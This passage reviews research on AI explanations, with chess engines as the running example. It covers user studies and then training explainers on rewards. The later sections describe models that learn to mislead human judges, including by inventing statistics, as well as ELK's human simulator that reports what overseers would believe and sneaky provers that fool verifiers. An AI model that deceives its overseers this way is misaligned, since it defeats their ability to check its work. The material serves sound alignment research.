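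Participants answered by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. People who saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. They also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and they took no longer.

The hardest case was an agent that failed because the researchers had removed an object it didn't need. Only 3% of people without the generated pictures found the cause, which is worse than guessing, compared with 27% of people with them. People apparently don't expect an agent to fail because something irrelevant is missing. These agents failed that way because the researchers had deliberately made them dependent on the exact surroundings they had trained in.

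The pictures may have helped simply because participants could compare two images and spot the missing object. The agents had only experienced the original world, so the generated pictures would tend to show that world. Giving the control group ordinary pictures of the original world would have tested whether people learned anything more about the agent. Singh and colleagues hope that such explanations will let people control an agent by changing its surroundings, but they didn't test this.

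The increase in trust is also hard to interpret, because every agent had just failed. At least one of the trust questions was about "the tool", so some participants may have been rating the explanations rather than the agent. If they were rating the agent, the explanations had made them trust it more even though they had only seen it fail.

Understanding can mean different things. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, had 124 people with no training in AI watch an agent make 14 decisions in a simple war game. At each decision, the agent's tank had to attack one of several objects. One group saw saliency maps, which the researchers told them showed where the AI's "eyeballs" fall. A second group saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. A third group saw both,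 and a fourth saw neither.

Participants predicted each of the agent's decisions before seeing it, and at the end they described how the agent worked. Only the group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. But this group also reported a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations it predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. So people who can describe an agent's general method may still fail to predict its next move.

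### Playing better with a description

Most club players care mainly about how well they play. Cui and colleagues tested this with 30 university students and 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's own solution, and ten with a description o3 wrote from Stockfish's strategy. The researchers rotated the puzzles so that each appeared in all three conditions.

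Students entered a move for every position that could arise if they played correctly, so the researchers could score the same answers against only the opponent's best reply (the main line) or against up to three replies. The table gives the average chance of winning at the end; optimal play scores 0.722. The rating groups use the Chess.com scale and cover the 25 students who reported a rating.

| Player | Main line: no help | Main line: book | Main line: o3's text | Up to three replies: no help | Up to three replies: book | Up to three replies: o3's text |
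|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated up to 800 | 0.415 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 |
| Rated 801–1300 | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.641 | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.550 |
| Rated 1301–2000 | 0.569 | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 |
| All students | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| o3 as player | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |

Both kinds of description helped every group. On the main line, students did better on average with o3's text, but when the test included other replies, they did better with the book. The two lower groups showed this reversal, but the strongest students did better with the book in both tests.

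The two descriptions' scores differ by only 0.031 on the main line and 0.018 with more replies, and the scores have standard deviations of about 0.13. Cui and colleagues report no significance test, so the reversal may be chance. The benefit of having any description is larger and more consistent.

If the reversal is real, the style of the descriptions may explain it. In one puzzle, White gives up the queen for a piece on d5 and wins the queen back with a knight fork. The book describes this in one sentence, naming the sacrifice and the fork. The text by o3 is much longer and lists answers to three of Black's replies. A beginner who understands the fork may be able to adapt it to a different reply, whereas one following a list has to find the right entry and read it correctly.

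The descriptions stayed on the screen while students played, so the scores measure how well they followed advice. Testing whether they learned anything would require giving them new puzzles later without descriptions.

### Why readers miss the errors

In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice, o3's text mislabeled the knight on d5 as a pawn. One participant in Cui and colleagues' study noticed errors of this kind in the descriptions. Anyone who knows the pieces can find such an error by looking at the board, but looking at the board won't expose a false claim about why the engine chose the move.

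Zhang and colleagues asked their students to mark anything in the explanations that was factually wrong or illogical. The students' marks had no significant relationship with the statements that the language model had invented. The odds that a student marked an explanation were about 1.6 times as high if it contained an invention, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 10. The researchers' conclusion that people cannot reliably detect such inventions is therefore somewhat too strong, because the study failed to find this ability but did not rule it out.

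The interviews afterwards showed that some students recognised that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the strategy of the agent they had watched, but still rated it as equally good or better. They argued that it could be true of an agent with a different strategy, so they were judging whether the explanation was plausible rather than whether it was faithful.

A related mistake is what psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Rozenblit and Keil in which people felt they knew how bicycles and zips work, but their confidence collapsed when they had to explain them in detail. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI model after reading explanations of it, but did poorly when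 they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

A fluent explanation encourages this illusion because the reader can follow every sentence. The club player knows why rooks belong on open files, so the comment makes sense, and the player can easily mistake understanding the comment for understanding the engine. Missing information is even harder to notice than false information. For example, a comment about the open file gives the player no reason to ask about a knight fork. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people are particularly likely to misinterpret an explanation when they struggle to identify what it leaves out.

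People may also believe that the explainer has more information than it does. In Admoni and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the text by interpreting the agent's behaviour, as the viewers did, but from more runs. Yet one participant praised the text for revealing what went on "behind the scenes" and felt able to identify "strategies and code that the agent is using". Another called the text objective and their own reading of the video subjective.

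People with AI experience have this problem too. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested 80 people with university degrees on the text that language models write before giving an answer. Participants saw one sentence from such a text and had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and experience with AI made no difference. Even on questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

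In one example, a model solving a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that gave the same distance changed nothing, although that sentence looks like the obvious source. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what the model wrote. The model may not have needed the earlier sentence because the original problem also gave the distance, so the test partly measures whether readers can guess which sentences are redundant. The test also uses a model's own text, with no second system explaining it. But if people can't tell which parts of a text influenced the next sentence when they can see the whole text, they are unlikely to do better with an engine whose calculations they can't see.

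### What would help a listener

Adding more explanation may make matters worse. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that extra material can make a system seem more trustworthy without improving people's understanding or performance. Giving listeners claims they can check would help more. For example, a player can test "if the knight were on a5, the engine would take the pawn" by moving the knight and running the engine again, whereas "the engine is worried about the knight" is hard to test.

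Many players won't bother to run this test, so the software could run it and show the result beside the comment. It could also ask players to predict the engine's choice before revealing it. A wrong prediction would show players that they understand less than they thought, much as trying to explain how a bicycle works does. None of the studies here tested whether this makes people more cautious about the next explanation.

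Stated confidence can help if it comes from evidence and not from the explainer's tone. In a second study, with 21 participants, Boggess and colleagues tested answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions about a team of robots. Their program bases its answers on many recorded runs. If the runs establish that task A came before task C, the answer is that A *must* be complete before the robots can do C. If the runs leave the order of B and C open, the answer is that B *may* need to be complete first. The competing method could not express this uncertainty and presented every condition as definite.

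Participants predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with the new answers for all three types of question. They also rated the new answers higher on all seven scales, including trust, and didn't take longer to respond. The word "may" can't account for all of the improvement, because the new method also captured how the robots depended on one another, which the older one largely missed.

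An explanation can also be honest about its uncertainty and still be useless. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the program marked all 153 conditions in its answers to "when" questions as uncertain. The older method listed 267 conditions and presented them all as certain. A warehouse worker would learn little from either, though the program's answers wouldn't mislead them about how much can be concluded from the records.

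Letting listeners ask about what the first explanation left out should help too. The club player could ask why the engine didn't take the pawn, which the comment about the open file doesn't explain. In the robot study, however, the researchers chose the questions. Real users may not know what to ask, and *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* cites research in which people typically didn't use tools for interpreting AI models the way their designers intended. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* also cautions that letting people explore a model for themselves doesn't guarantee they will understand it.

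### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

Tests with language models as listeners sometimes give the same result as tests with people. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the rescue agents' next moves from the explanations it had written. When an exploring agent's move was ambiguous, GPT-4 predicted the next one correctly 90% of the time from path-based explanations and 5% of the time from sample-based ones. Without any information about the agent's behaviour, it was correct 30% of the time, so the sample-based explanations made its predictions worse. The students also predicted better with the path-based explanations, so testing on either GPT-4 or students would have favoured the same explainer.

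When GPT-4o ranked the explanations for correctness, it favoured the path-based ones over the sample-based ones, while the students had no clear preference. But GPT-4o had the true explanation for comparison, and the students might have agreed with its ranking if they had also seen the true explanation. A model with this answer key can estimate whether an explanation is correct, but we can learn little from its judgment about how convincing the explanation will be to people without the key.

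The chess experiment gives a more direct comparison, because o3 and the students played the same puzzles from the same descriptions. With up to three replies, o3's text closed 69% of the gap between o3's unaided play and optimal play, but only 27% of the corresponding gap for the students. On the main line, o3 played optimally while the students fell well short, so a researcher who had tested only o3 would have concluded that the text couldn't be improved for that test.

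With up to three replies, o3 did better with the text it had written, while the students did better with the book. Cui and colleagues mention earlier studies in which language models preferred text by language models to text by people. The students' small advantage with the book could be chance, but there is good reason to expect a difference, because a language model can take in a long list of variations at once, while a player rated 700 may lose track of the position after the second move.

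Models are therefore best suited to early rounds of testing, where researchers need to compare many versions of an explainer. The final candidates need human listeners with the skill level of the intended users, since even among the students, which description worked better depended on their rating. It would also make sense to include a few explanations that the model listener ranked low, because o3 would have screened out the book in this experiment.

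## What training rewards teach an explainer

A developer who can score explanations will soon want to use the scores to train an explainer. The score then becomes a *reward*, and training changes the explainer in whatever way raises the score. A scoring flaw that slightly distorts a test can then affect everything the explainer writes.

### Reporting the agent or imitating the listener

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the vault carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans look good only because they tamper with the camera. The developers therefore train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The argument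 that this can fail goes as follows:

1. The predictor represents facts that the video doesn't show. If it predicts a picture of a diamond because a thief will tamper with the camera, the tampering must be part of its calculation.
2. People can give reliable answers only about situations they understand, so the reporter trains on those.
3. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these answers right. A *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the predictor's states and puts them into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video.
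4. In the training cases, what people believe is true. Both reporters give the same answers, so they score equally.
5. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.
6. The training score therefore doesn't determine which reporter the developers get.

Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. If people get 200 of 10,000 answers wrong, a translator that answers all 10,000 correctly loses points on those 200, while the simulator loses none because it copies the mistakes.

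In the chess version, the agent is a superhuman engine, the explainer is a language model that reads the engine's activations, and the club player marks each comment right or wrong. Suppose the player can spot a knight fork up to two moves ahead. Both kinds of explainer mention forks that close. But the rook move sets up a fork that is six moves away. The translator still mentions it, while the simulator writes that the rook takes over the open file, because the player would believe that.

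Chess is easier than the vault in one way, since a patient player can play out the six moves and find the fork, but it is harder in others. A language model has learned from human commentary what players tend to believe, but it has to learn from scratch what the engine's activations mean. Christiano and colleagues also ask only about facts in the outside world, such as where the diamond is, while a chess explainer has to give the engine's reasons. The player can confirm that a fork exists, but not that the engine moved because of it. Even a direct translator trained on the player's marks might report forks that the engine represents but doesn't use.

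### How likely is the human simulator?

Training can produce a human simulator, but this argument doesn't show that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is the most natural thing to learn, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening. They look for any case where a method could fail because they want one that still works for systems far more capable than people. Someone who cares only about present systems can accept the whole argument and still expect training to produce a translator.

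Another objection is that the argument treats the predictor as a tidy network of variables linked by probabilities, which no real neural network is. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that a method that fails in this simple case is unlikely to work in a messier one. The paper also has no formal definition of what a model "knows", and considers only clear cases, such as those where part of the calculation tracks the real diamond and improves the predictions for that reason.

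One remedy is better training answers. The person who planned the tampering could label the video, or AI assistants could help people understand more of what they see. In chess, a grandmaster could replace the club player. The simulator would then have to be right in more cases, but an explainer could simulate the grandmaster and still fail where no person understands the engine.

Other remedies penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have:

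| What the penalty discourages | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator needs no model of a person | Translation gets more complex as the agent's concepts get further from human ones |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse the agent's work | Working out what a person would believe may be quick |
| Reliance on late stages of the agent's calculation | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video | After the tampering, what people will believe may be settled before the theft is |
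| Inconsistent answers in similar cases | The simulator's answer changes when tampering becomes visible | The reporter may learn to keep a false story consistent |

A penalty on complexity could easily backfire in chess by favoring an explainer that repeats what club players believe over one that translates Leela's activations. Club players use short rules such as "Rooks belong on open files," so their beliefs are probably much simpler to reproduce than a translation of the activations.

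Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A reporter could earn this reward by using the state to choose randomly among stories that fit the video. A chess explainer could likewise use Leela's activations to choose randomly among plausible reasons for a move. Its comments would change whenever the activations changed, but the player would learn nothing about Leela from them.

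In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for even the worst case at about 50%.

### What four rewards leave open

The argument concerns rewards based on people's answers, but developers also use other rewards. Each reward constrains some part of an explanation, and the rest depends on chance or the explainer's earlier training.

| Reward | What it constrains | What could still be false |
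|---|---|---|
| Listener approval | How convincing the comment is | Anything the listener can't check |
| Strength of the recommended move | The move | The reasons for it |
| Reconstruction of an internal state | Whether the text identifies the state | Individual claims about the state |
| Agreement with a checker | Whatever the checker can test | Usually, how the agent reached its decision |

### Approval

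*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on approval. For each question about a long story, a language model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Its reward came from another model that imitated human judgements. After training, 35 people had three minutes per answer to decide whether it was right.

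A second model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes each to judge them. The students tended to try only a few simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong output in cases the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
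|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | General preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the person judging it cited them as a reason to agree. When training rewarded correctness instead, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

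These results are weaker evidence about ordinary training than they appear. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the model that gave the rewards never saw the story. The model being trained saw so little of the story that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

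Researchers reran one of the three experiments with a newer model, gave both models the full story, and had the answering model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that it was exploiting the reward. They didn't repeat the human study, and they don't dispute that training on approval can encourage misleading answers.

The flaw makes the original experiment more relevant to explainers. A club player who judges a comment about the engine's reasons is in much the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story. Even so, a model trained in such conditions may not learn to persuade at the expense of accuracy. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. They defined exploiting the reward as accuracy falling while the reward rose, which would miss a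 model that became more convincing while remaining equally inaccurate.

### Strong moves and checkable solutions

Rewarding strong moves avoids relying on the listener's opinion. Bhaskar and colleagues selected QUEEN's training examples by the quality of their moves, arguing that a good explanation requires a good move. This approach makes sense for teaching chess, but not for explaining an engine's mistakes. If KataGo ignores a ring-shaped group, an explainer trained this way would learn to recommend the right move, not to describe what led KataGo to the wrong one.

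Rewarding only the result can also make the text harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school maths and rewarded it only for correct answers. As training continued, people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging the model's work. Late in training, the text was largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

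Their alternative is a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The game has several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that do.
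3. The next verifier trains on solutions from both roles, so it sees the tricks that fooled the previous one.

The benefit carried over to people, who judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly as training went on. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. People became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

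The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. When they made the verifier's approval the only reward, the prover could learn to write solutions that convinced the verifier even though more than 80% of them were wrong, although verifiers from later rounds were generally harder to fool. Another pilot study found no significant change in how accurately people judged those solutions.

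Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver works out the problem, and a translator rewrites its solution for a weaker verifier. These three correspond to the agent, explainer and listener. The translator's answers were correct 56.9% of the time, against 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a single model trained with a method like Kirchner and colleagues'. The single model couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its much lower score.

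The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, which Kim and Lee call faithfulness. By that standard, an explainer would be faithful if it always defended the engine's rook move, whether it gave the fork or the open file as the reason. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish between letting people check an answer, which they call legibility, and showing how the model reached it. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

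Both methods also need problems with known answers. A chess verifier could use Stockfish to check whether a move is good, but nobody has a list of Leela's reasons to check explanations against.

### Reconstruction and a reward for facts

A natural language autoencoder needs no such list, because its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no drop in false claims during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

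The descriptions were also becoming more useful. A model that read only a description from any one of Anthropic's four published autoencoders could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. But 76% to 93% of the claims in these descriptions had no support in the text the agent had read. For a text that gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description suggested Kristopher Ellis and then Tracy Ellzell. The percentage of unsupported claims may overstate the error rate, because a true claim about the agent's plans would count as unsupported if the text didn't mention them.

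Lek and colleagues identified one thing that the usual reward misses. With activations scaled to length 1, the lowest possible average error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A description that correctly narrows them down to the first two halves the possibilities. But the average of those two is (0, 0), as it was for all four, so the error is still 2 and the description earns nothing extra.

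Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help a model remove it. If the noisy activation lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same description rules out (0, 1), so it now earns a reward. With this change, 61% to 73% of the claims had no support in the text, compared with 78% to 84% for the usual training, and the descriptions were about as useful. Lek and colleagues say that the richer reward still doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are faithful to the agent's computation.

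In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative. In descriptions from one of the published autoencoders, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher because the test isn't very sensitive. In a small artificial world where every fact was known, all five runs of the usual training produced *private codes*, false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A reconstructor trained separately relied on them far less. Šekrst and Geld had warned of this danger. Rewording or translating a description might not expose such a code, because the false meaning survives the change.

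Dingeto then rewarded the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction. The verbalizer's score rose, but a separate check of each claim showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the score counted.

Training the agent itself to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations worked better. On a small pretrained language model, a probe could read those facts reliably after this training, but a new verbalizer stated them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. This method does not help someone who wants to understand an existing engine.

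A 2026 forum post proposed a simpler change, a reward for getting facts right. It adds a score g, the share of names and numbers in the description that appear word for word in the text the agent was reading. If a description mentions Jake and 17 but only Jake appears in the text, g is 0.5. The post reports results for one model with 27 billion parameters:

| Training with the added reward | Fact score g | Fraction of variance explained |
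|---|---|---|
| None (usual reward only) | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 steps | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 steps | 0.417 | 0.419 |

The descriptions became more accurate without making reconstruction worse. Training rewarded g directly, so some rise in it was to be expected. Better evidence comes from language-model judges, which preferred the new descriptions in 83.6% of comparisons. In an earlier comparison, the same judges preferred descriptions written after the usual training to those written before it only 54.5% of the time.

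The post also reports that swapping all the names, numbers and quotations in a description damaged the reconstruction about three times as much as changing its topics and style. This is consistent with Dingeto, who changed one claim at a time, because details that matter little individually can have a large combined effect.

Even a perfect fact score would cover only what the agent had read, and correct names might make a false claim about the agent's suspicions more believable. The same reward would prevent a chess explainer from naming the wrong square for the fork, but not from wrongly giving the open file as the reason for the move.

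### Can a reward target the process?

Experiments on an agent can be used to reward explanations that match its process, without an answer key of its real reasons. Someone who already had that key would have little need for an explainer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. The model earns 1 if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

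In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. Adding "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take credit. The explanation should then mention the secrecy, and a model that only repeats the story about a generous colleague gets no reward.

The researchers measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation is zero if the model always mentions the insertion or never does. If 50 of 100 insertions matter, and the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the rest, the correlation is 0.6. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on questions unlike those in training.

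Models trained only to predict which insertions would change their answers learned to do so, but still rarely mentioned those insertions in their explanations. Training on random words transferred weakly to cases where the influence was an opinion stated by the user, and only in one of the two models. Training on user opinions did not transfer to random words.

Cheah and colleagues had models explain themselves, but the same reward could train a separate explainer. In the club player's game, a program could move the knight so that it no longer threatens the fork, run the engine again, and reward the comment for mentioning the fork only if the engine changes its move. It could test the open file the same way. The engine now supplies the training answers, so an explainer that imitates the player's beliefs loses reward whenever those beliefs are wrong about what affects the engine's move. That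 removes the tie between the translator and the simulator for every factor the program can vary.

A reward can favour some true claims about the agent's reasons without anyone knowing those reasons in advance, but it is limited by the experiments behind it. If either of two reasons would be enough for a move, changing one at a time leaves the move the same, so the explainer learns to mention neither. The reward also can't distinguish engines that respond identically but calculate differently, because it tests only behaviour. A reward based on how engines respond to changes in their internal states might, but someone would first have to establish what each change means. Someone also has to choose which factors to vary, and a comment about an untested pattern would earn no reward even if that pattern was the engine's real reason.
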